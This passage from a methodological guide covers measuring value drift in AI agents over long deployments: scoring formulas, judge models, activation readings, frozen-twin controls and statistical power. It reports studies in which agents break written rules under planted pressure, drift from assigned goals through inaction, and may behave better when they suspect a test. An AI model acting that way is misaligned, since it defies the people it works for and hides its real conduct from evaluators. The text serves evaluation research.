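Here $\alpha(t)$ is the investment in goal-serving shares at step $t$, $\theta(t)$ is the budget, $b$ marks a baseline run without pressure, and $e$ marks the run under evaluation. If the agent invests 80 per cent of its budget in goal-serving shares in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.2. Uninvested money also counts toward the score, because the program kept reminding the agent to invest.

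The inaction score applies when an agent has to change course. The researchers told an agent whose real goal was low emissions to pursue profit first, as a temporary step, and then to return to its real goal and sell the high-emission shares. At the end they measured the share $\psi$ of the portfolio still held in stocks bought for the temporary goal:

$$\psi = \frac{\beta(t_N)}{\Omega(t_N)}, \qquad GD_{\text{inaction}} = \max(0,\ \psi_e - \psi_b)$$

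where $\beta$ is the value of those stocks, $\Omega$ the value of the whole portfolio and $t_N$ the final step.

Across 20 random seeds, scores for drift through inaction were consistently higher than scores for drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right shares after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones as the temporary phase grew longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had an action score above zero in 240 runs, yet its inaction score reached 0.72 in the hardest condition, which combined the longest temporary phase with messages urging profit. When asked for its goal at the end of each run, it never named a drifted one. Arike and colleagues conclude that stated goals matched behaviour. This holds broadly across the four models, but Sonnet's failure appeared only in the shares it didn't sell, not in its purchases or stated goal. A value battery should therefore include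 jobs in which the agent must undo or correct something.

The scores count any movement towards the goal as zero, so chance variation can only push the average up. If the difference between paired runs has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score will be about 0.04 even though nothing has drifted. This mattered little in an experiment designed to push agents one way, but a study lasting months should keep the sign of each difference.

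A further experiment shows why each test should start in a fresh session. When the researchers emptied the agents' context windows after the temporary phase but left their portfolios unchanged, the agents no longer drifted more after longer phases. They had mostly been continuing a pattern visible in their recent actions. A test given at the end of a day's work would partly measure this imitation.

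Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, applied the method to software work. They gave coding agents a written rule and 12 programming requests in random order. In one condition, the rule was to send user records in raw form because the data would be more useful, and in the opposite condition it was to anonymise them. Except in control runs, the researchers planted comments in the code opposing whichever rule was in force, ranging from a colleague's casual tip to a warning about outside auditors. Other rules set security against convenience or efficiency. The researchers ran each condition ten times per model.

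GPT-5 mini followed the raw-data rule when there was no pressure, but broke it almost every time when comments appealed to privacy. When a rule put efficiency ahead of security, the model's violation rate under pressure rose to 100 per cent by the ninth request. It seldom broke a rule that protected privacy, but Grok Code Fast 1 broke that rule when comments argued that anonymising made the data less useful. The models broke written instructions mostly in favour of values they already had from training, so these curves are not evidence of new values.

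The mirrored design is still very useful for finding new values. Let $v_U$ be the violation rate when the rule favours usefulness and $v_P$ the rate when it favours privacy. The difference $v_U - v_P$ measures the agent's lean towards privacy, and the average measures its general readiness to break rules. If both rates rise by 0.2 between measurement points, the agent has become less obedient but its lean towards privacy is unchanged. If one rises while the other falls, its preferences may have changed.

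Saebo and colleagues scored violations with a program that searched the code for fixed strings, which they found more reliable than a judge model. Such a program will give the same result for the same code in any month, but it cannot detect intent. One rule required agents to paste supplied passwords into the code, and any agent that left them out counted as breaking the rule, whether it objected or forgot. In control runs, the program found rising violations by GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1, but a judge looking for deliberate violations did not confirm them, and the researchers suspect lapses of skill. They left refusals out of the score. A long study should count refusals separately, because an agent that refuses more often over time changes which cases are left to compare.

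### Transcripts scored by a judge model

Some values show only in how an agent handles a long job, such as whether it volunteers bad news or glosses over it. A string search can't detect this, so researchers have another model read the transcript and score it. Scoring specific aspects separately works better than giving one overall score. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026), a Qwen model judged how well responses fitted a given persona. On the strictest measure and the harder of two personality benchmarks, its accuracy was 0.36 when it gave one overall score and 0.61 to 0.62 when it judged task behaviour, stance or style separately. Separate scores are especially important for value drift because a judge asked for a general impression may react to a change in manner. Berczi, Kim and colleagues found that a model can fully adopt a persona's voice without any change in its behaviour.

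Judges built from similar models may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is less reassuring than it appears. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) used the same set of models to play the personas and to judge them, so the judgments were not independent. The study notes that a panel of several models reduces this problem but does not remove it, and that human ratings are still necessary.

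Changing the judge halfway through a study can make the scores jump even if the agent has not changed. Researchers should record the judge's exact version and instructions, keep every raw transcript, and rescore them all in one batch at the end. They should shuffle the transcripts and remove the dates so that the judge cannot tell which are early and which are late. An open-weight judge on the laboratory's own machines is safer than a hosted one, which its vendor may alter or retire. If the judge has to change anyway, both versions should score the same sample of old transcripts to measure how much the change shifts the scores.

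Even an unchanged judge can mistake a change in the agent's tone for a change in its values. To test for this, researchers can rewrite some early transcripts in the agent's later style while keeping every decision the same. If the scores for the original and rewritten transcripts differ, the judge is reacting to style.

### Readings of internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. To find a persona vector, researchers record these while the model shows a trait, such as flattery, and again while it avoids the trait. They average each set and subtract:

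$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}, \qquad r = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The reading $r$ measures how far a new set of activations $h$ lies in the direction of the trait. The first persona-vector studies, in 2025, covered only a handful of traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extended the method to 53 traits in two open-weight models, and sorted them into traits a model shows by default, latent traits that can be amplified, and traits that resist amplification. A vector that cannot alter a trait may measure it poorly, so researchers should check that a vector can alter its trait before they rely on it.

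Internal readings may give early warning, as they did in Kaplan's medical-advice experiment. If an agent learns only by writing notes, researchers can use the same vector for the whole study. If training changes the weights, the old vector may no longer point towards the trait, so researchers have to derive it again at every measurement.

The main weakness is that a reading can track something other than the value of interest. Lu and colleagues found that Gemma moved away from its usual assistant character during some writing tasks, which they attributed to users asking for particular creative voices. Such requests pose little threat to an agent's values. A new kind of work could shift the reading in the same way, so researchers should use the same fixed set of prompts for every reading.

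Researchers can also test whether the direction influences behaviour. Anthropic reports that it does, since holding activity near the assistant character stabilised behaviour in situations that would otherwise have led to harmful output. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found that a "truth" direction had little influence. Four models playing a scholar from the year 1500 endorsed 41 to 89 per cent of the falsehoods people believed then, compared with 3 to 6 per cent normally, and the readings of a truth probe shifted in step. But removing the truth direction from the models reduced the effect by only 0 to 13 per cent, so the probe tracked the change in the models' answers but measured something that did little to cause it.

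### From a single test to a series

Researchers first need to choose target values, which the agent's work puts under pressure, and comparison values, which nothing in the work should affect. For the bookkeeping agent, the target might be how it weighs disclosure against punctuality, and the comparison might be how it weighs the privacy of payroll records against a colleague's convenience. If both change together, the likely causes are general ones, such as noisier answers, weaker obedience, or an unannounced change to a hosted model.

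Researchers then write several parallel forms of each item, keeping the conflict the same but changing the companies, amounts and wording. A test that never varies may measure behaviour in only one setting. *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026) re-examined Anthropic's repeated test for a tendency of Claude models to slip into spiritual talk. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 5 per cent of conversations between two copies of itself, which suggested that the tendency had almost gone. But it did so 98 per cent of the time when a single copy talked alone.

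Parallel forms are never perfectly equal, and if an easier form is used only in the fourth month, its effect on scores will look like a change in values. Researchers can try every form on the released agent beforehand and give the forms to different agents in different orders. They can also include a small core of identical items at every measurement point, which removes one source of noise.

A value measure can be repeated safely only if the agent never learns that it took the test. At each measurement point, researchers save the agent's complete state, including its weights, instructions, memory and files, and start a copy from it, which they delete after the test. The copy works with simulated tools, so it cannot email a real client or leave a file for the original to find. Each test item can have its own copy, so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

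The copied agent must retrieve its memories exactly as the original would. If the program favours recent notes, a copy whose clock is a week ahead may read different notes. Researchers also need to keep test transcripts out of any data that later trains the agent. Some commercial services offer no way to copy the memory, so they are unsuitable for this kind of study.

The next step is to measure how much the score varies when the agent has not changed. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) calls the spread across independent runs of the same system "replication variance" and counts only larger differences as drift. In a long study, researchers can estimate this spread by testing the unused agent on several days, with different forms of the test and new calls to the judge. If one score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two scores has a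 standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. When $s$ is 4 points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so a 5-point change in one agent is weak evidence of drift.

A low-noise measure may still fail to detect real change. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), which measures how stored information about a user alters a model's reasoning, includes a good check for this. Content-free changes to the prompt raised its reading for Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 11.3 per cent over the noise floor, which was not statistically significant, while news of a major life event raised it by 77.8 per cent. A value battery can be checked in a similar way by adding irrelevant notes to the memory of one copy of the agent and an explicit order to put deadlines first to the memory of another. The score should barely change for the first copy and change a lot for the second.

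An item can also change its meaning as the agent learns. For example, if the firm has negotiated a grace period for late accounts since the agent's release, missing the deadline does less harm than before, and the agent may choose differently even though its values haven't changed. Each item should state the relevant facts, and researchers should ask a separate copy of the agent to explain what each option would lead to and who would be harmed. If the explanation has changed since release, they should analyse that item separately. Another warning sign is when answers to one item change but answers to other items about the same value don't.

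An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would at work. Testing disposable copies prevents the agent from remembering earlier tests, but months of work on real ledgers could still make it better at spotting an artificial one. Suppose the agent always discloses when it suspects a test and does so 60 per cent of the time otherwise. If its suspicion rises from 10 to 40 per cent of test tasks, its disclosure rate rises from 64 to 76 per cent even though its values haven't changed. Growing suspicion could also hide a real decline.

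The best way to keep an agent from recognizing a test is to build the tasks from its own recent work, changing only what the conflict requires. For their simulation, Arike and colleagues kept only news articles and emails that a model rated as more likely to be real than generated. Researchers can search an agent's written reasoning for mentions of tests or simulations, though it may suspect a test without writing so. After the copy has made its choice, they can ask it how likely the job was to be artificial, and ask the same of copies that have just done genuine past jobs. If the agent gets better at telling the two apart over the months, a change in its score is harder to interpret. Researchers can roughly estimate how much suspicion alters the agent's choices by running a version with obvious signs of a test, such as joke company names.

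### A small battery for the bookkeeping agent

The following battery would suit a study of whether praise for speed leads the bookkeeping agent to put punctuality ahead of disclosure. Researchers run every part except the forced choices on 20 disposable copies of the agent and use a program to score the results where possible.

| Part | What the copy faces | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Target choices | 40 dilemmas between disclosure and punctuality | Percentage choosing disclosure |
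| Comparison choices | 40 dilemmas between payroll privacy and convenience | Percentage choosing privacy |
| Month-end accounts | An unexplained £1,840 discrepancy that will take until after the deadline to query | Copies that report it |
| Correction | A colleague's draft, due in an hour, that wrongly states the books balance | Copies that correct it |
| Unrelated job | A delivery plan with a fault that will delay dispatch if the agent mentions it | Copies that mention it |
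| Skill check | Accounts with a similar discrepancy and no deadline | Copies that find it |
| Meaning check | Questions about the results of filing late | Copies that answer as at release |

Suppose the target score falls from 80 to 62 per cent in four months, and the difference between two tests of an unchanged agent has a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The comparison score goes from 85 to 84. Of 20 copies, the number that report the discrepancy drops from 18 to 11, and the number that correct the draft from 16 to 6. All 20 still find the discrepancy when there is no deadline, and their answers about late filing are the same as at release. The agent now handles accounts differently, and neither lost skill nor noisier answers explains the change.

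Results on the delivery plan suggest whether the change is local learning or value drift. If 17 of the 20 copies mentioned the fault at release and 16 do so now, the agent has probably learned something about this firm's accounts or its owner's wishes. If only 9 do so now, the change has spread to work where nobody praised the agent for speed, and value drift becomes a serious possibility. Because all 20 copies come from one agent, these results cannot show whether other agents in the same job would have changed in the same way.

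## Control conditions that separate drift from noise

In the example above, the bookkeeping agent chose disclosure over punctuality in 80 per cent of dilemmas at release and in 62 per cent four months later. Its memory had grown, but the company hosting the model may also have changed the model, and a larger memory can alter answers regardless of what the notes contain. To show that the agent's experience caused the fall, researchers have to compare it with copies that ran over the same months without some part of that experience.

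### What a before-and-after comparison misses

In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that the model kept the same name throughout, so researchers could not tell which version they had tested. A study that measured a GPT-4o agent during those four days could have recorded a change in values unrelated to the agent's memory.

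Many providers offer pinned versions, which are dated releases that they promise not to change. These help, but researchers can't easily check that the underlying system has stayed the same. Ristea and Mavroudis sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names for two months in 2026 and recorded the code that OpenAI attached to each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. Each of the four pinned versions returned between 37 and 163 different codes. A new code may reflect only new hardware or serving software, so this doesn't prove that the models' answers changed.

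Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between requests, so the researchers looked for shifts in the averages. They found 37 suspected changes over more than four months, none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The average rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, there is about a 25 per cent chance of at least one during a four-month study of one endpoint.

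Of those 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Using an open-weight model therefore protects a study only if the laboratory runs it on its own machines and keeps the same files and software throughout. For a hosted model, the one-letter check costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23 per cent of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through one large gateway returned the necessary probabilities. The check also doesn't identify what changed. Researchers should therefore rerun reference agents, which are saved copies of the released agent, on the full test battery at every measurement point.

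Context length can also change an agent's behaviour, even when the model is pinned. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful requests and added up to 200,000 random tokens to the context. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent, while Grok 4 Fast's fell by at least half from about 80 per cent. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku never refused to answer questions containing a false premise at 2,000 tokens of context, but refused 89.6 per cent of them at 128,000. An agent whose notes fill more of the context window each month could therefore refuse more or less often simply because its context is longer.

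Simulated users can change too. A language model usually plays them, so an update to that model may make them more patient or more demanding. Researchers should pin this model as well, save all messages, and occasionally give the current agent some of the users' opening messages from the first month. The agent also affects its users, who may complain more once it becomes brusque, and researchers need the saved messages to recognise this as a consequence of the agent's behaviour.

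Researchers should rescore the control agents' transcripts with the final batch in case the judge has changed. Even a judge that stays the same can score inaccurately. Xue, Ding and colleagues tested agents with memory in *PAST-Bench* (2026) and checked their judge against two human scorers on 48 samples. The judge's score was within 0.25 of the humans' average in 69 per cent of cases, while the two humans were within 0.25 of each other in 98 per cent.

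### The frozen twin

The frozen twin gives an estimate of how much the score would have changed without any learning. If $L$ is the learning agent's score, $F$ the twin's, and 0 and $t$ mark release and a later measurement point, the difference in their changes is

$$D = (L_t - L_0) - (F_t - F_0)$$

Suppose the agent's disclosure score fell from 80 to 62, while the score of its twin, a copy that learned nothing, fell from 80 to 71. Then $D = -18 + 9 = -9$. The twin's score fell half as far as the agent's, so a change in the model, test or judge probably caused half of the agent's fall.

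The subtraction removes shared changes but adds noise. If each score has a standard deviation of 4 points and the errors are independent, $D$ has a standard deviation of 8, so a 9-point difference in a single pair is weak evidence. Giving both copies the same test forms on the same day reduces the noise because some of the errors then cancel.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) used this comparison to measure learned skill. Each system ran a sequence of related tasks with its accumulated experience, then the same tasks without it, and the difference in reward was called the gain. On a database task, the best system's gain came largely from runs in which the version without experience scored zero, while the version with experience held steady. In a drift study, a gap could likewise open because the twin's values changed and the learning agent's did not, so researchers should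 plot both scores as well as the difference.

Freezing an agent means more than stopping it from writing notes. During testing, *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) also froze outcome logs, records of which memories the agent had retrieved, and decisions about which to discard. Any of these can change what an agent reads next.

The twin, a copy of the agent that does the same work but carries nothing from one session to the next, roughly doubles the cost of running the tasks. A reference agent that only takes the tests is cheaper and should get the same scores as the twin, because the twin keeps nothing from its work. The twin is still necessary for comparing how the two copies behave on the job, or when files left in a shared workspace can influence later sessions. Both copies should receive tasks from a fixed list. Otherwise the agent's decisions will change which tasks it gets later, and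 the two will no longer be doing the same job.

A frozen twin cannot rule out every effect of a changed model. An update might make the model follow its notes more closely, which would alter the learning agent's choices but not those of a twin without notes. Researchers can check for this by saving the agent's memory each month and retesting the old copies. If the first month's memory produces different scores in the fourth month, something other than the agent's experience has changed.

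### Changing what the memory contains

The agent also differs from its twin simply because it has a memory. A neutral-memory control accounts for this difference by using equally long notes from work that did not put the target value under pressure. Random text is a poor substitute, since Hadeliya and colleagues found that it lowered GPT-4.1-nano's task performance more than coherent text did. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared no memory, neutral memory and biased memory.

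The best neutral notes come from a second group of agents that do the same accounts. Their users praise something irrelevant, such as neat layout, as often as the first group's users praise speed. This doubles the number of working agents, but it controls for praise as well as length. Both groups need the same limits on stored and retrieved notes and on the number of updates, as *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) requires in its comparisons. They also need the same program for tidying memory. In *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026), agents that maintained their memory had a success rate 1 percentage point lower than agents that did not over the first 100 tasks, but 8 points higher over tasks 301 to 400.

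Giving an agent another agent's memory can test whether the change depends on beliefs about a particular user. If the weights are frozen, a fresh copy that receives a colleague's entire memory is equivalent to that colleague, so the result is only another repeat. A more useful donor is an agent that was praised for speed at a different firm. Researchers tell the recipient where the notes came from and that it now works for someone else. If it still puts punctuality first, a belief about its own employer's wishes is a less likely explanation, though it may assume that all employers want the same thing. *Learning on the Job* (2026) used a related design to study skill. It gave other models a frozen memory and compared each model's performance with and without it.

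A human can also remove the agent's judgments from its notes. "Queried the £1,840 discrepancy, a pointless delay" becomes "Queried the £1,840 discrepancy; filed two days late." If the agent's choices return to baseline, its judgments were probably sustaining the change. If they do not, the remaining facts may be enough to sustain it. The editor should keep reports of what users said, because removing these would also remove information about their wishes. Editing is slow and subjective, so two people should independently edit the same sample. The editor should also reword another set of notes just as heavily but leave the judgments in, to show whether rewording alone has an effect.

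### Repeated runs and different orders

Two agents that start from the same state and receive the same tasks can end up different, because a chance success or mistake early on influences what they store. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran web-browsing agents three times under identical conditions. On one set of 180 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with one kind of memory. In 17 of 24 comparisons, memory increased the standard deviation between runs. Three runs give a poor estimate of any single standard deviation, but the overall pattern suggests that the spread among copies with learning turned off will often understate the spread among learning agents. Researchers should therefore repeat the learning condition as well as the control.

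Task order also affects results. The same memory system raised success by 1.5 points when tasks came in their usual order, roughly from easy to hard, but lowered it by 4.5 points on average when Ye and colleagues shuffled them. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reordered five learning episodes while keeping the episodes, settings and random seeds fixed, and a different method performed best under each of three orders. A bookkeeping agent that meets its most impatient client in the last week may appear to have drifted when it would have recovered a month later. Each order requires a full set of runs, and some work cannot be reordered, such as monthly accounts that depend on the previous month's.

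*Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is a useful model of how to separate these effects, although it measures driving skill and not values. The researchers further trained two planners, programs that choose a car's path, on seven groups of driving scenarios, one group at a time. They tried four update methods on each planner and ran each combination three times, twice in one order with different random seeds and once in reverse, for 24 runs in all. They tested the resulting planners in simulations where the car's actions affected what happened next.

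Their main comparison was always with the planner as it stood before any updates. Studies of continual learning often measure forgetting against the score just after training on a task, which can miss damage that training did immediately. The two are related by

$$\Delta_{\text{fin}} = \Delta_{\text{end}} + \tfrac{6}{7}\,\text{BWT}$$

$\Delta_{\text{fin}}$ is the average change in score from the starting planner to the final one. $\Delta_{\text{end}}$ is the average change from the starting planner to the planner that has just trained on each group. Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change after that training, for the first six groups. On a score from 0 to 1, the updates made one planner clearly worse than its starting version, with a $\Delta_{\text{end}}$ of −0.130 and a $\Delta_{\text{fin}}$ of −0.135. Its BWT was only −0.007, which on its own looks like no forgetting. A drift study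 that compares each month only with the month before could similarly miss a large total change.

An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual cases. When retested on scenario groups it had learned earlier, that planner lost 116 passes and gained 117 across its runs. Some of this was chance, because two seeds of the same method disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios at the end. In a value battery, researchers can count the dilemmas whose answers flipped and compare that count with the number that flip between repeated runs.

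Li and colleagues used two seeds to judge whether training order mattered more than chance. They ranked the four update methods by final score and measured agreement between rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Agreement between seeds was 0.95 for one planner and 0.84 for the other, but agreement between the original and reversed orders was only 0.41 and −0.03. Much of the second planner's difference came from one group of scenarios with stationary cars. Training on that group last lowered the final score, but when it came earlier, the next update largely undid the damage. Li and colleagues could see this because they measured after every update, whereas a final test alone would have given a different answer for each order. Their estimate of chance variation is weak because it rests on only two seeds, both run in the original order.

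### Equal amounts of neutral training

If an agent's weights change, comparing it with a frozen twin cannot show whether the content of the training mattered. Elcock and colleagues found that even training on worked mathematics solutions shifted their models' alignment scores. The control for content is an agent trained on neutral work, with the same number and length of examples, number of training steps and settings.

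Systems that make the same number of updates may not receive the same amount of training, because each update can include a different number of training steps. In *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access* (2026), a system that took one step per update made 9.4 updates on average, while one that took three steps per update made 4.9. The second system still took more steps in total, about 15 compared with 9.

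ContinualDrive used a similar control, repeating some runs with 10,000 examples from each scenario group. The stationary group still did far more damage than any other, but about half as much as in the full run, so both its content and its size mattered. A drift study using this control needs an extra training run for every one in the main arm, and researchers have to find data that resembles the agent's job but doesn't put pressure on the target value.

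### Which memory caused the result?

Controls can show that memory changed an agent's behaviour without showing which memory did it. Xue and colleagues built PAST-Bench to study this problem for skill. They gave agents 204 tasks in 26 families, with each task in a fresh session, and compared performance on later tasks with and without access to what the agent had stored. They kept the prompts, tools, scoring and random seeds the same. With one agent program, memory raised the overall score by 0.13 to 0.24, depending on the model. As further controls, they supplied outdated or irrelevant memories to test other explanations.

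The researchers also measured whether the agent had stored the right information, retrieved it and applied it. Two agent programs both gained 0.13 from memory, but scored 0.64 and 0.57 on this measure. One agent had learned that outside observers must not receive meeting notes, then sent the notes to an observer without consulting that rule. Finding a relevant entry in an agent's memory therefore does not prove that the entry influenced a decision.

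Reading a note just before a decision doesn't prove that the note caused it either. The bookkeeping agent may have six notes about impatient clients, any one of which would be enough to make it file on time. Deleting a single note would then change nothing, even though the notes together caused the behaviour. Xue and colleagues describe their measure as evidence about the pathway, not causal proof, and suggest deleting, replacing or corrupting stored items to get stronger evidence. After the main run, researchers can make these changes or swap whole memories between agents, if they saved the memory at each measurement point.

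### A design with memory and weights as separate factors

The following study varies whether the agent has memory, whether its weights update, and whether users praise speed or layout. All agents start from the same state and do the same accounts. Each run has a matching run in every other main arm, with the same task order and the same simulated users except for what the users praise.

| Arm | Memory | Weight updates | Praise | Compare with | What the comparison tests |
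|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Frozen twin | Off | Off | Speed | Its score at release | Changes in the model, tests or judge |
| 2. Second twin | Off | Off | Layout | Arm 1 | Leaks through files or tests; expect no difference |
| 3. Speed memory | On | Off | Speed | Arm 4 | Effect of speed praise through memory |
| 4. Neutral memory | On | Off | Layout | Arm 2 | Effect of having any work memory |
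| 5. Speed training | Off | On | Speed | Arm 6 | Effect of speed praise through weights |
| 6. Neutral training | Off | On | Layout | Arm 2 | Effect of any training of that size |
| 7. Both, speed | On | On | Speed | Arm 8 | Effect through both routes together |
| 8. Both, neutral | On | On | Layout | Arms 4 and 6 | Effect of combining memory and training |
| 9. New order | On | Off | Speed | Arm 3 | Effect of task order |
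| 10. Borrowed memory | Notes from another firm | Off | Speed, in the notes | Arm 3 | Dependence on beliefs about this employer |
| 11. Stripped notes | Arm 3's notes, edited | Off | Speed | Arm 3 with reworded notes | Effect of the agent's own verdicts |

Let $d_{mw}$ be the score under speed praise minus the score under layout praise, where $m$ and $w$ are 1 if memory and weight updates are on and 0 if they are off. The interaction between the two routes is

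$$I = d_{11} - d_{10} - d_{01} + d_{00}$$

Suppose speed praise lowers disclosure by 12 points through memory alone, 5 through weights alone, and 25 when both are on, with no difference between the twins. Then $I = -25 + 12 + 5 = -8$, so the two routes together lower disclosure by 8 points more than the sum of their separate effects. One possible reason is that the notes change how the agent works, and training then updates its weights on records of that work. To test this, researchers could train another copy on the records from arm 5 while it keeps the notes from arm 7.

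A causal claim about memory requires at least arms 1, 3 and 4, with several independent runs of each. Comparing arms 3 and 4 shows whether praise for speed made the difference, and comparing each with the frozen twin (arm 1) shows which of them moved away from the released agent. A separate claim about weight updates also requires at least arms 5 and 6. A claim that memory and weight updates reinforce each other requires all eight main arms, although arm 1 can replace arm 2 if nothing outside memory and weights carries over between sessions.

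## How many agents and measurements a drift study needs

The number of independent runs each arm needs depends mostly on how much agents with the same kind of experience differ from one another, which a small pilot can estimate. Studies usually need more agents, and fewer answers from each, than people expect.

### Why answers from one agent count for less

Suppose ten bookkeeping agents each answer 50 dilemmas after four months of work. The study has 500 answers, but all 50 answers from one agent depend on the same memory. A single early note about an impatient client could affect every one of them. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, here the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between agents. If $m$ is the number of answers per agent, the design effect is

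$$DE = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

and dividing the total number of answers by it gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information. With $m = 50$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is 10.8, so the 500 answers are worth about 46. A researcher who treats all 500 as independent still gets the right average but reports a standard error 3.3 times too small. Asking each agent 500 dilemmas would raise the 46 only to about 50, whereas ten more agents would double it.

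The independent unit is therefore the agent's whole history from release to test. If every agent keeps the books for the same firm, their histories are not fully independent, and the results describe only that firm. Each matched set of agents should work for a different firm.

Researchers can easily choose the wrong unit of analysis in any test of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage was three times the naive one. *GYROval* (2026) calculates that, in its 225-scenario test of cultural values, counting each repeated run separately would inflate the sample to 6,750 and make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

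The value of $\rho$ has to come from data. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) measured correlations of 0.08 to 0.16 among agent sessions in the same code repository, which would make the 500 answers equivalent to roughly 60 to 100 independent ones. A drift study should estimate $\rho$ itself, late in a pilot, because copies of an agent are identical at release and differ more as their histories diverge.

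Adding agents does not reduce an error that they all share, such as a judge model's bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring variation from the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt made standard errors 53 to 70 per cent too small in two applications. The resulting confidence intervals became less reliable as the data grew, because they narrowed around the wrong value.

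A judge's error rate can also differ between arms. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, gave office agents the same test requests at successive stages of memory growth, and had people check 855 pairs of responses. By their counts, the judge wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the safe responses written with memory and 5 per cent of those written without it. These errors alone could produce a gap of about 12 points between the arms. They argue that the error rate does not depend on how much memory has built up, so the upward trend they found would remain even though the measured levels are too high.

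### Agents per arm

Let $d$ be the difference between two arms in their average change, divided by the standard deviation of that change among agents in the same arm. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, each arm needs

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

agents. That is 44 per arm for $d = 0.6$ and about 392 for $d = 0.2$. If agents' changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, these correspond to differences of 6 points and 2 points.

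Matching agents across arms reduces the number needed. If each agent has a partner in the other arm with the same firm and task order, and partners' changes have a correlation of $r$, the study needs $15.7(1-r)/d^2$ pairs. With $r = 0.3$, 31 pairs can replace 44 unmatched agents per arm. Researchers should not count on this reduction until a pilot has measured $r$, since early chance events can make partners drift differently.

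Kaplan uses an equivalent rule, in which the smallest drift a test can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors. It counts each question and its six paraphrases as one independent unit. With thirty questions, the smallest detectable drift would be about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model and the trait, and halving it takes four times as many questions. This calculation is right for testing whether one particular model has changed. It cannot show how a kind of experience usually affects agents, because that requires testing more agents that have had the experience.

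### What repeated measurement adds

Twelve tests of each agent give a more precise estimate of its change than two do. If $\sigma$ is the noise in a single score and the tests come at equally spaced times $t = 1, \dots, 12$, the standard error of a fitted straight line's slope is

$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_j (t_j - \bar t)^2}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{143}} \approx \frac{\sigma}{12}$$

With 4 points of noise, the slope has a standard error of 0.33 points per interval, or 3.7 points over the 11 intervals from first test to last. Subtracting the first score from the last would give an estimate of the change with a standard error of 5.7 points.

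The gain is smaller when the aim is to compare groups of agents, because agents really do change at different rates. For this case, Zhao and Edland (2021), in *Power formulas for mixed effects models with random slope and intercept*, give a formula from medical trials:

$$n = \frac{15.7}{\Delta^2}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_j (t_j-\bar t)^2}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the arms' average slopes and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the agents' true slopes. More tests shrink only the second term in the brackets. Suppose $\tau = 1$ point per interval, $\sigma = 4$, and the researchers want to detect $\Delta = 0.6$, which adds up to 6.6 points over the study. They need 49 agents per arm with twelve tests, 56 with only a first and a last test, and 44 even if every score were free of measurement error. Ten extra tests of every agent therefore reduce the sample by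 seven agents per arm, but they are more useful for showing the shape of each trajectory.

Zhao and Edland's example follows the same pattern. A trial of an Alzheimer's treatment would need 360 patients per arm if it lasted 18 months and 296 if it lasted 24. By their figures, it would still need 240 even with perfect measurement.

They also warn that people respond differently to a treatment, so slopes tend to vary more in the treated arm than in the control arm. A drift pilot should therefore include agents that learn from pressured work. The true slopes of frozen twins should hardly differ, so a pilot with only frozen twins would badly underestimate $\tau$.

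The study has to compare slopes between arms, because a single arm's slope can differ from zero for reasons other than drift. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through an Enron employee's mailbox from before the company's collapse, violations accumulated even without memory, because the emails became more sensitive.

The simplest sound analysis fits one line to each agent's scores and then compares the two sets of slopes. Treating one agent's twelve scores as independent readings around a line is risky, because a random walk often looks like a trend. A mixed-effects model combines the two steps and copes better with yes-or-no answers and missed tests. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of grammar learning in 72 separately trained models, includes a term for each test item and one for each training run. A drift study can add slopes:

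$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{disclose}) = \mu_a + \beta_a t + u_i + b_r + s_r t$$

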